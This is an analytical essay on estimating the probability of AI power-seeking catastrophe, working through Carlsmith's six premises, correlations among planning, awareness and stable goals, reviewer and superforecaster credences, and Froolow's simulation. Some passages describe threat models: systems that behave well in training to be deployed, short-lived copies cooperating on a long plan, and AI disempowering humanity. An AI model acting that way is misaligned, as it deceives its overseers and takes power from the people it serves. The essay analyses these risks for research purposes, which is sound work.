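The probability of awareness given planning is the one most likely to be too low. A sceptic may doubt both properties because she expects highly capable AI to consist of specialised tools. If such systems turn out to plan, that expectation was probably wrong, and she has lost her main reason for doubting awareness. Training on internet text makes awareness even more likely, so the right figure may be well above 90%. Someone who writes down 70% to sound cautious would make two of the errors Yudkowsky describes, by updating too little on the evidence of planning and by avoiding a high probability.

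It is less clear how far planning and awareness should raise the probability of stable goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all three properties, so finding the first two should increase trust in their view. Someone who thinks developers will build whatever is useful also expects planning and awareness, but not goals that last beyond a job. Planning and awareness are evidence against the sceptic's view, but they don't help to decide between the other two views.

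Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a coherence theory, on which capable systems develop lasting goals, 40% to a usefulness theory and 40% to a tools theory. The theories give these probabilities for a highly capable system:

| Theory | Initial trust | Planning | Awareness | Stable goals | Trust after finding planning and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 31% |
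| Usefulness | 40% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 63% |
| Tools | 40% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 6% |

If the properties are independent within each theory, planning and awareness each have an initial probability of 69%, and stable goals 30%. Multiplying these figures gives a 14% chance of all three. But planning should raise the probability of awareness to 84%, and planning and awareness together should raise the probability of stable goals to 41%, which makes the joint probability 24%.

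Stable goals remain less likely than not, because the usefulness theory is still twice as probable as the coherence theory. More evidence of planning or awareness would not change that ratio, since both theories predict them equally well. To raise the figure much further, the forecaster would need evidence about something the two theories predict differently, such as whether highly capable systems keep pursuing an objective after the job that required it has ended.

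## Catastrophes that need only some of the properties

If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, a catastrophe follows, so the catastrophe is at least as probable as all six being true. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5.1% as a lower bound on the risk from AI power-seeking by 2070. If his credences are too high, the true risk could be below 5.1%.

He gives three examples of how power-seeking could end in catastrophe even if one of his premises is false. If premise 3 is false, someone might still accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. If premise 2 is false, people might still build APS systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Systems that don't meet the definition of an APS system might also seek power. He adds a percentage point or two for cases like these, but calls the size of the addition "especially unprincipled".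 He also says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

The addition still leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power. For example, AI might give power to the wrong people, or misaligned systems might ruin humanity's future without trying to gain power. An estimate of all AI catastrophes would have to include these, but Carlsmith gives no figure for them.

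### How much risk lies outside the premises

The addition raises Carlsmith's estimate to between 6.1% and 7.1%. On these figures, if AI power-seeking causes a catastrophe, there is a 72% to 84% chance that all six premises were true.

A high share makes sense, because most scenarios in which AI disempowers humanity include the premises. Somebody must have built the systems, had some reason to use them, and failed to make them safe. Premise 3 is the most likely exception, since people could lose control even if safe systems were easy to build. For example, modules that are safe on their own might behave like an agent when they interact.

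Others think catastrophe depends much less on the premises. A commenter under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post about strategies for reducing AI risk, writes that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. The commenter was replying to Yudkowsky, who had mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the commenter's correction that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, which requires more than someone trying, and that APS systems are a narrower category than agentic AI.

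The correction makes the 80% easier to defend, but it also shows how a catastrophe could happen even if premise 2 is false. One group can build a dangerous system even if most have no strong reason to. If 50 research groups each have an independent 2% chance of building one out of curiosity, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

The commenter gives premise 2 a probability of about 90%, or perhaps 95%. The commenter isn't more confident because another kind of AI might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. That AI might narrowly miss the APS definition, for example because the models it plans with don't represent power accurately.

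Carlsmith's credences imply a 13% chance that APS systems become feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them. His last four credences multiply to 9.9%, so if AI were as dangerous in this case as it would be with strong incentives, the extra risk would be 13% × 9.9%, or 1.3 percentage points. That is within the one or two points he already adds. His estimate would double only if AI had about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe without strong incentives, four times the chance he gives it with them. Someone who believes that probably also thinks he is far too optimistic about premises 3 to 5, in which case most of the disagreement is about those premises.

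The share outside the premises also depends on how strictly people read the definition of an APS system. Under Carlsmith's loose standard, many borderline systems that went on to seek power would count as APS systems. A stricter reader would put the same takeovers outside the premises. That reader should then give premise 2 a lower probability and add more for takeovers outside the premises, which leaves the total risk unchanged.

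An estimate that covers only power-seeking could leave out much more risk. *Wei Dai's Shortform* discusses several "non-takeover AI risks", including concentration of power, persuasion and manipulation by AI, and the welfare of AI systems. Dai thinks at least one of them probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. For instance, the economics of advanced AI might naturally favour concentrated power, and protecting AI welfare might require a good understanding of consciousness.

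An unlikely risk can still be unacceptable, so this isn't a probability of catastrophe. But none of these dangers clearly requires an AI system that plans, understands power and keeps its goals. If these dangers make up most of the risk, evidence about how those properties are correlated will have little effect on the estimate of the total.

### Adding up the eight combinations

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for a disaster. The disaster is then at least as probable as the most probable condition. Real risks can mix conjunctive and disjunctive patterns, as when a disaster happens if A and B are both true, or if C is.

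One calculation covers all these cases. Highly capable AI can have or lack each of the three properties, which gives eight combinations, from none of them to all three. The total risk is

the sum, over all eight combinations, of P(combination) × P(catastrophe | combination).

Suppose each of the three properties has a 50% probability. Awareness again means knowing how power works, with or without planning. If the properties are independent, each of the eight combinations has a probability of 12.5%. In the earlier model with scale as a common cause, the probability is 36.5% for all three properties, 36.5% for none, and 4.5% for each of the other six combinations. If the properties are perfectly correlated, AI has a 50% chance of having all three and a 50% chance of having none.

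Suppose also that AI with all three properties has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI with none has no chance. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the total risk depends on the risk from AI with only one or two of the properties.

| What a catastrophe requires | Independent | Scale as common cause | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 1.25% | 3.65% | 5% |
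| Planning, and either awareness or stable goals | 3.75% | 4.55% | 5% |
| Nothing in particular: each property adds a third of the 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one property | 8.75% | 6.35% | 5% |

If a catastrophe requires all three properties, the risk is four times smaller when they are independent than when they are perfectly correlated. If any one property is enough, independence raises the risk from 5% to 8.75%, because the probability that none of the properties is present falls from 50% to 12.5%.

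When each property adds the same amount of risk, correlation doesn't change the average risk, because AI has 1.5 of the three properties on average however they are correlated, and each adds 3.33 percentage points.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, like a printer and ink, and substitutes if one can replace the other, like butter and margarine. Similarly, two properties are complements if each adds more danger when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less.

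For two properties, we can work out exactly how much this matters. Suppose the probability of each property stays fixed, but the probability of having both rises by one percentage point. The probability of having only the first must then fall by a point, and so must the probability of having only the second. The probability of having neither rises by a point. The total risk therefore changes by one percentage point multiplied by

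D = risk with both + risk with neither − risk with only the first − risk with only the second.

Suppose the risk is 10% with both planning and awareness, 2% with planning alone, 1% with awareness alone and zero with neither. D is then 7%. If each property has a 50% probability, going from perfect correlation to independence lowers the probability of having both from 50% to 25%. The risk falls by 25% × 7%, or 1.75 percentage points, from 5% to 3.25%.

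Separating two properties lowers the risk if they are complements (D is positive), leaves it unchanged if their effects add (D is zero), and raises it if they are substitutes (D is negative). With three properties, we can check each pair while holding the third fixed, but D may be positive for some pairs and negative for others. In the table's second row, awareness and stable goals are substitutes once AI plans, but neither is dangerous without planning. Separating all three properties lowers the risk in that row, but by much less than when a catastrophe requires all three.

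This result holds only if the probability of each property stays the same. Someone who becomes convinced that an AI can have some of the properties without the others may also decide that one of them is less likely. Suppose a forecaster switches from assuming perfect correlation to assuming independence, and also lowers her probability of planning from 50% to 30%. If the properties' effects on risk are additive, her estimate falls from 5% to 4.3%, entirely because planning is less likely. If any one property is enough for a catastrophe, her estimate rises to 8.25%, even though planning is less likely.

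### Planning and awareness

In the standard argument for power-seeking, planning and awareness are dangerous mainly in combination. A planner that doesn't understand power, like AlphaGo, has no reason to seek it, and a system's knowledge of power adds little danger if the system doesn't use that knowledge to plan.

However, training might produce power-seeking without planning. Carlsmith mentions that a system could come to seek power for its own sake because gaining power was correlated with good performance in training. He also sketches an argument that doesn't refer to planning. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain result in many complicated situations, and we have reason to expect it to do the same in a new one. If gaining power would help bring about the result there, we should expect the system to seek power.

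If this argument works, planning adds less danger to a system that already understands power. But Carlsmith thinks the argument is less convincing if developers trained the system to get its results without visibly seeking power, since that training might carry over too. He finds the case for expecting power-seeking strongest when it assumes that something like planning will develop.

AI can also do harm without seeking power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system that runs the electrical grid for two towns sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but the system doesn't hack into other computers or resist when people take it off the grid. He thinks such failures are much less likely to become existential catastrophes, because the system can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power. Nuclear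 contamination is similar because it is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to a hostile AI because they copy themselves, although they lack both planning and awareness.

A danger that doesn't depend on planning or awareness adds the same amount to all four risks in the formula for D. These additions cancel, so the danger raises the total risk without changing how much correlation matters.

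When people misuse an AI system, their planning can take the place of the system's. For example, a system that understands power but doesn't plan could advise somebody planning a coup. If this raised the risk from awareness alone in the earlier example from 1% to 8%, D would be zero, and separating the two properties would no longer lower the risk. Carlsmith excludes such cases from his estimate, so planning and awareness may be strong complements in his estimate but much weaker ones in an estimate of all AI catastrophes.

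### Planning and goal stability

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives the example of an AI system that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, taking over won't help it get the coffee. The example is about a short time horizon, but the same reasoning applies to a system that drops its objectives every five minutes. A system that has lasting goals but can't plan has no way to work out that power would serve them, so planning and goal stability also look like complements.

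How long a goal has to last depends on how quickly the system can take over and use the power it gains. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says many takeover plans would probably require a fair amount of patience. Greater capability can make up for less stable goals, because a more capable system may need less time. A goal that lasts a week is too short-lived for a takeover that takes a year, but not for one that takes a day.

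This may not be enough for the permanent disempowerment in premise 5. Carlsmith suggests that systems with short-term objectives are more likely than those with long-term objectives to give up power once they have finished with it. But people might not recover from even a brief loss of control if the system destroyed what they needed to rebuild.

An organisation could also supply the stability that its AI systems lack. Carlsmith notes that systems with short-term objectives can do parts of a long task, including writing long-term plans. A company could follow a five-year plan with a series of systems that each work for one afternoon. None of these systems would have lasting goals, though the series would if it were treated as one system. The risk is the same either way, but only someone who assesses the systems separately will conclude that power-seeking doesn't require goal stability.

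Stable goals can also make planners safer. A system might pass its safety tests and then acquire different objectives when its developers update it. Carlsmith warns developers to watch for this when they improve a system's capabilities. Suppose 80% of planners have safe objectives. If goals are stable, these planners are harmless and the other 20% each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an average risk of 6%. Stability then makes planners safer on average if unstable goals would give every planner an 8% risk, but slightly more dangerous if that risk would be 5%.

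Planning and goal stability are therefore complements if most planners have dangerous goals, but not necessarily if most have safe ones. A planner with safe goals could pose more risk if those goals were unstable.

### Awareness and goal stability

Deception is the clearest reason to think awareness and goal stability are complements. A system that behaves well in training just to get deployed must understand that deployment would give it more power and must keep its objective until then.

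Carlsmith points out that many objectives could lead a system to behave well in training as a means to an end, while relatively few involve wanting to behave well for its own sake. Selecting for good behaviour might therefore produce many systems that behave well only until they can pursue other objectives. More optimistically, he suggests that the systems that perform best might be those that really care about what the training rewards. The danger from this kind of deception largely disappears if a system lacks awareness or loses its objective before deployment.

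Awareness could still be dangerous without stable goals, because power is useful for almost any objective. A system that gets a new objective every week might have a reason each time to seek money or access to computers. Its power would grow only if some of what it gained lasted beyond that week. But it might spend everything on the current objective, since it would have no reason to save for the next one.

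Copies could also remove the need for one long-lived system. Carlsmith notes that an agent has reasons to help other agents with similar objectives, including copies of itself and later systems from the same training process. A series of short-lived copies could carry out a plan that no single copy would run long enough to finish. They would still need a stable goal, since they would cooperate only if they shared an objective.

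### Risk that remains without all three properties

Each of the three properties probably usually adds more to the risk of deliberate power-seeking when the others are present, though there are exceptions, such as planners whose goals are safe. Other dangers, such as misuse, could remain even if some or all of the properties are missing. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it has all three properties and a 1% chance otherwise.

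With each property at 50%, the total risk is 5.5% under perfect correlation, 4.3% with scale as a common cause and 2.1% under independence. Going from perfect correlation to independence therefore cuts the risk by more than half. It would cut the risk by three quarters if combinations missing at least one property carried no risk, instead of 1% each. If those combinations each carried a 5% risk, the total would fall only from 7.5% to 5.6%.

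## What sensitivity analyses of the estimate show

With Carlsmith's numbers, treating planning and awareness as independent instead of perfectly correlated lowers the estimate by about one percentage point. Doubts about other premises can change the estimate much more, especially if errors about the premises tend to go in the same direction.

### Carlsmith's own tests

When Carlsmith tried low values for his premises and then high ones, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He did not publish the values, but we can roughly gauge them by assuming that his six credences were equal. Each would have to be about 46% to give 1%, and about 86% to give 40%. A forecaster can therefore reach either end of the range without an extreme opinion about any single premise.

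Carlsmith also tried sampling, in which a program repeatedly picks six credences at random, each from a range, and multiplies them. The results covered a somewhat narrower range, because six random picks are rarely all low or all high. If each credence were independently as likely to be low as high, all six would be high only once in 64 tries on average. He warns that sampling fails to capture some correlations. If the credences always moved together, all six would be high half the time, and the extreme results would deserve much more weight.

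Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He took this as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

He also checked the estimate with a three-premise version, assigning 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The 35% is below his usual 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives.

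The three credences multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from six premises. These results are inconsistent, because the three premises are true whenever all six are, so they must be at least as probable. With the first two credences fixed, the third would have to be at least 22.6%. The gap is small, and Carlsmith rounds both results to 5%, but it shows that such numbers are hard to keep consistent even when someone tries.

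### Separating the three properties

The recalculations in this section are illustrations, not Carlsmith's own figures. The first set keeps his other five credences and replaces his 80% for premise 2 with the probability that a highly capable system both plans and has awareness. The substitution is rough because premise 2 is about incentives. Awareness again means knowing how power works, whether or not the system plans.

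If planning and awareness were both certain, the estimate would be 6.4%. The table shows how the estimate changes if each has an 80% probability, and if a catastrophe also requires stable goals, which have a 50% probability.

| How the properties are related | Planning and awareness | Planning, awareness and stable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Correlated scores, r = 0.5 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
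| As correlated as possible | 5.1% | 3.2% |

The estimates range from 2.1% to 6.4%, and correlation accounts for only part of this threefold difference. Lowering the probabilities of planning and awareness from 100% to 80% each reduces the estimate from 6.4% to 5.1%, even if the two always occur together. Treating them as independent lowers it further, to 4.1%. Requiring stable goals as well halves it to 2.1%, mainly because they are only 50% likely.

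The last column also depends on two assumptions that lower the estimate. The first is that the later premises don't already include doubts about goal stability. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 overlaps with those doubts, because it partly reflects the chance that systems won't look far enough ahead to deceive anyone. The second is that systems without stable goals pose no risk. If they were a third as dangerous as systems with stable goals, the independent figure would be 2.7% instead of 2.1%.

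### Which premises matter most

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their credences and main objections. Nine reviewers gave a usable number for every premise, and their answers show how much informed readers disagree about each one.

The next table varies the credence for one premise at a time and keeps Carlsmith's credences for the other five. It uses the second-lowest and second-highest of the nine answers, so that one unusual reviewer can't set the range.

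| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 30% to 77% | 2.4% to 6.1% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50% to 90% | 3.2% to 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 15% to 75% | 1.9% to 9.6% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% to 90% | 2.4% to 7.1% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 20% to 90% | 2.6% to 11.6% |
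| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 70% to 98% | 3.8% to 5.3% |

Premise 2, which contains most of the doubt about planning and awareness, affects the estimate less than any other premise except the last. Premises 3 and 5 each change the estimate by a factor of more than four. Separating all three properties produces a smaller, threefold range, even though it includes a new requirement for stable goals.

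The reviewers may have interpreted premise 2 differently. Thorstad, who gave it the lowest credence, 20%, wanted more clarity about planning and about how much strategic awareness a system needs. Eli Lifland, who gave it 90%, also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what qualifies as an APS system rather than how likely dangerous systems are.

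Changing one premise at a time also understates how much the result can vary. The estimate ranges from 0.1% with the low figure for every premise to 41% with the high figure for every premise. These extremes are more plausible if a person who is too optimistic about one premise is likely to be too optimistic about the rest.

### Doubts that move together

An estimate can rise if a forecaster's uncertainties about the premises are linked, which is called credence dependence. Suppose she can't decide whether to give each of six premises a probability of 20% or 80%, and thinks the two figures equally likely to be right. Her average for each premise is 50%. If her six uncertainties are independent, the probability that all the premises are true is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. But if the same underlying question determines whether all six probabilities are 20% or all six are 80%, she should average the two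 products. The low product is almost zero and the high one is 26.2%, so the probability is 13.1%.

For two uncertain probabilities p and q, the general rule is

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance is positive if p and q tend to be high together, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In the example, two premises whose probabilities rise and fall together have a covariance of 0.09, which raises their joint probability from 25% to 34%.

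Doubts can also move together in smaller groups:

| How the six uncertainties are related | Probability that all six premises are true |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1.6% |
| Three separate pairs | 3.9% |
| Two separate groups of three | 6.8% |
| All move together | 13.1% |

The eightfold range is much wider than the range produced by correlations among the three properties in Carlsmith's estimate, partly because it comes from more factors and partly because the forecaster is so unsure about each.

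Credence dependence doesn't by itself show that Carlsmith's 5.1% is too low, because a forecaster who updates properly after each premise has already accounted for it. Carlsmith tried to do this, explaining his 65% for premise 4 by saying that premises 2 and 3, if true, make harmful failures much more likely. His estimate would be too low if his numbers were averages that ignored what the earlier premises imply. Suppose his 40%, 65% and 40% for premises 3 to 5 were such averages, and there was an equal chance that all three should have been half as large or that all three should have been 1.5 times as large. The correct estimate would then be 9.0%. But if he had already made the adjustment, raising the estimate to 9.0% would count the same correlation twice.

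### Dependence among the reviewers

The reviewers' credences show how large this effect can be when combining a group's opinions. Averaging the nine complete sets of credences for each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's six credences and averaging the nine products gives 11.2%.

The second method is better for anyone who trusts the nine reviewers equally, because it keeps each reviewer's view intact. The first method creates an imaginary reviewer who is moderately worried about every premise, though few of the real reviewers are.

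The averages depend heavily on two people. Daniel Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44% and Lifland's to 30%, and together they account for almost three quarters of the total behind the 11.2% average of the products. Without Kokotajlo, that average falls to 7.1% and the product of the averages falls to 4.0%, so the gap between the two figures is not due to him alone.

A 2023 analysis calculated, for each pair of premises, whether reviewers who gave one a high probability also tended to give the other a high probability. It calculated these correlations in log-odds, a scale on which the difference between 98% and 99% is larger than the difference between 50% and 51%. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at least 13 being positive would be only 0.4%.

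The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations aren't independent, since they all come from the same six sets of answers. The analyst also admitted that they might have left the matrix out of the post if it had shown the opposite. Nate Soares had grouped several premises together, so the analyst filled in the missing values by splitting his 95% figures evenly. This gave Soares about 97% or 98% for each of five premises, which makes positive correlations more likely.

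Among the nine reviewers who answered every question, 10 of the 15 correlations are positive. Under the same assumptions, chance alone would produce at least that many about 15% of the time.

Some pairs of premises still look connected. Reviewers who expect safe AI to be hard to build (premise 3) also tend to expect a failure to end in permanent disempowerment (premise 5). The correlation between these two premises is 0.93, and is still 0.79 without Thorstad, who gave both less than 1%.

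The evidence about premise 2 is much weaker. Its correlation with premise 3 is 0.62 among the nine reviewers, but it falls to −0.17 without Thorstad. The other eight reviewers' estimates therefore give no sign that people who expect strong incentives to build APS systems also expect those systems to be hard to make safe, though eight people are too few to settle the question. These are also correlations between opinions, so they don't show whether planning, awareness and stable goals tend to occur together in AI systems.

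### Surprise at one's own number

A better test for the multiple-stage fallacy is to compare the product of a person's credences with the probability that person gives directly. Garfinkel's credences multiplied to 0.4%. In a comment on the collected reviews, he says this surprised him because he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He was open to the possibility that the number of premises had lowered his answer, even if catastrophe does require many things to go wrong.

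Small changes would be enough to explain the difference. Garfinkel gave 15% to premise 3 and 30% to premise 5. If he had failed to adjust for earlier premises and the right figures were 30% and 60%, the product of his estimates would be 1.6%.

Kokotajlo also gave an overall probability (65%) well above the one from his separate credences (44%). He attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy.

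These two cases suggest that multiplying can produce a lower number than a person would otherwise give, but they don't show which number is more accurate. Kokotajlo already believed the method was biased, so he had a reason to choose a higher overall figure. Garfinkel's figure of a couple of percent was a guess, made after he had seen the result, about what he would have predicted. For most of the other reviewers, the overall figure in the collected table is the product of their credences, allowing for rounding, so it provides no independent check.

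### The superforecasters' numbers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
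| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Planning and awareness account for almost none of the disagreement. Making premise 2 certain would raise the superforecasters' product only from 0.21% to 0.23%. Using Carlsmith's credences for premises 5 and 6 would raise it to 4.0%, close to his own estimate.

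Premise 6 is that a future in which AI systems had taken power from humanity would be bad, which Carlsmith points out is largely a philosophical question. Some of the gap between 5.1% and 0.2% therefore comes from differences in philosophical judgment rather than in predictions about what will happen.

At least one forecaster, a superforecaster with expertise in AI, gave two sets of answers based on different definitions of strategic awareness. These distorted the medians in the public spreadsheet, so Carlsmith averaged the two sets. A vague definition of a property can therefore change an individual forecast, even when the group as a whole is confident in premise 2.

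The overall probability of 1% is about five times the product of the six separate figures. This gap is not necessarily evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the way Good Judgment combined the forecasts could produce it without any bias. For each question, the company took the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. The person in the middle for one premise may be near the top or bottom for the next, so the product of the six medians need not match any forecaster's view.

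Multiplying medians can be misleading, as with the nine reviewers' estimates. The medians for their six premises multiply to 9.6%, but if we first multiply each reviewer's credences, the median of the nine products is only 3.5%. The product of medians is too high for the reviewers, whereas for the superforecasters it is lower than the stated figure. Psychological bias can't explain the difference between 9.6% and 3.5%, because both come from the same credences.

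The superforecasters' process may have added further differences. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and some others joined. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and used everyone's latest answer. The forecasters behind the median for one premise may have differed slightly from those behind the overall figure.

Good Judgment's survey included a question that could separate bias from aggregation. It explained the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith quotes this question but doesn't report the answers. The individual overall probabilities he published are less useful for this purpose if people calculated them by multiplying their credences. For example, one AI expert gave an overall probability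 of 0.000009%, almost exactly the product of that person's six credences.

The superforecasters also answered a more direct question. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two figures multiply to 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's premises. We would expect this if long arguments lead to low estimates, but the direct question also allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe, uses a different definition of advanced AI, and doesn't require all of Carlsmith's premises to be true.

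### Froolow's simulation

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), by Froolow, a writer with a background in health economics, argues that uncertainty about several premises makes a low-risk world more likely than people realise. Its much-discussed headline estimate, produced by a simulation, is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control.

Froolow's estimate is not a direct revision of Carlsmith's 5%, because it assumes that someone eventually builds AGI, with no 2070 deadline. Carlsmith's estimate would be 7.9% on a similar assumption, that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Froolow also requires that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, to separate loss of control from misuse.

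Froolow asked readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities, and 42 people replied. The simulation then ran 5,000 times. For each of the six questions, each run picked a respondent at random and used their answer, then multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations.

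The risk was below 3% in just over half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Most results were low because one small factor makes the whole product small, and no later factor can make up for it. If the first four probabilities in a run are 60% and the fifth is 10%, their product is 1.3%, and a probability of 100% on the last question leaves it unchanged.

One disagreement is over how to summarise these results. The simple average of the 5,000 runs was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. Froolow instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back into a probability.

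Critics objected that the geometric mean of the odds gives the wrong answer for someone who has to act on the estimate. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%, the probability of catastrophe is 25%, and a fair insurance premium would reflect that. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. It can be a reasonable way to combine several experts' forecasts of the same event, but the runs are supposed to represent different worlds we might be in. Froolow replied that the whole distribution was more important than either average, and that funders should try to find out whether we are in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

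The other main objection concerns credence dependence, the correlation between one person's answers to different questions. The simulation takes each answer from a random person, so it treats the answers as independent. If someone is pessimistic about every question, the simulation mixes their answers with other people's, and their consistent pessimism is lost. Froolow acknowledged that correlation could break the method. For instance, if developers built AI by copying a human brain in software, that might determine both when AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

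In reply to a commenter, Froolow measured the effect by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The simple average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Part of the difference may come from missing answers, which the two methods handle differently. Still, mixing the answers seems to have cut the simple average almost in half, much as averaging the reviewers' premises separately cut the estimate from 11.2% to 5.6%.

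Froolow thought an error of this size was tolerable when people's estimates already differ by a factor of ten or more. That is a fair defence of the claim that the risk may well be low, since multiplying each respondent's own estimates also gave a low result for many of them. But the 1.6% figure depends on using the geometric mean and independent sampling, both of which lower it. Reversing both choices gives 17.3% from the same survey.

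The survey also gives some evidence on whether multiplying leads to low estimates. Respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying their average answers to the six questions. Among the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct estimates are higher by only about a quarter to a third. Some of this gap could again come from multiplying averages, so any bias in how individuals multiply may be even smaller.

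Premise 2 again had little effect. The respondents' average for strong incentives was 97.2%, so raising it to 100% would increase the product by only about 3%. Low-risk and high-risk runs had similar answers to this question, but differed much more on whether AI that gains some power would go on to disempower humanity. However, the question was about incentives to build "AGI systems" and did not mention planning or awareness. Respondents who were sure that companies would want AGI may have doubted that it would have those properties.

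### Putting dependence into the model

Froolow expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project to improve on this work by mapping how the steps towards catastrophe affect one another. One standard way to build such a model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain fact has arrows from the facts that influence it and a probability for every combination of their values. The modeller has to write down how the facts depend on one another, instead of trying to keep this in mind while choosing each credence.

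A small network can reproduce Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose that, if his first two premises are true, there is a 25% chance that AI progress will be sudden. Sudden progress makes each of the next three premises more likely:

| Premise | If progress is sudden | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 70% | 30% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 85% | 49% |
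| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 60% | 13% |

These invented numbers reproduce Carlsmith's credences. Premise 3 has an average probability of 40%. If it is true, the chance that progress is sudden rises from 25% to 44%, which makes the probability of premise 4 about 65%. If premise 4 is also true, that chance rises to 57%, and the probability of premise 5 is 40%. With his other credences unchanged, the network gives the same overall estimate of 5.1%.

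Representing a correlation explicitly therefore doesn't have to raise the estimate, but it does show what the estimate depends on. In this network, the risk is 17.6% if progress is sudden and 0.9% if it is gradual, so evidence about the speed of progress would be very valuable. A forecaster who forgot to update the chance of sudden progress, and kept it at 25% throughout, would give premise 4 a probability of 58% and premise 5 only 25%. Her estimate would be 2.8%, just over half the correct figure.

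Such a model has the weakness of needing more numbers than the original argument. Carlsmith's version needs six credences. The network needs two for each premise that sudden progress affects, plus the chance of sudden progress, and a second common cause could double the number again for each of those premises. Nobody can measure most of these probabilities. A wrong arrow in the network can also mislead a forecaster more than a wrong credence, because it changes how she interprets all later evidence.

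A network for planning and awareness would need the probability of awareness in systems that plan and in systems that don't, ideally at several levels of scale. In the earlier illustration, where each property has an 80% probability, finding out that highly capable systems plan would raise the estimate by a quarter whatever the correlation, from 4.1% to 5.1% if the properties are independent and from 5.1% to 6.4% if they always occur together. The remaining chance that a planner lacks awareness does depend on the correlation. It would be 20% if the properties are independent, 14% if their scores are correlated at r = 0.5, and zero if they always occur together.

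## Whether planning and awareness have risen with capability

AI models that score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning also tend to complete longer tasks, which is some evidence that planning has risen with capability. The evidence about awareness is mixed. Most of it comes from comparing models with one another, which doesn't directly give the probability used in a conjunctive estimate, that a highly capable system has both planning and awareness.

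### What comparing models can show

Suppose researchers test 100 old models and 100 new ones. Each old model has a 10% chance of planning and a 10% chance of awareness, while each new model has a 90% chance of each. Within each generation, the two properties are independent. Across all 200 models, the correlation between planning and awareness is about 0.64, but among the new models it is about zero. A forecaster estimating the chance that the next new model has both properties should multiply 90% by 90%, which gives 81%. Raising this figure because of the 0.64 correlation would count the difference between the generations twice.

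A correlation can also be useless when the properties always occur together. If every highly capable model had both planning and awareness, the probability of having both would be 100% among those models, but nobody could calculate a correlation because neither property would vary.

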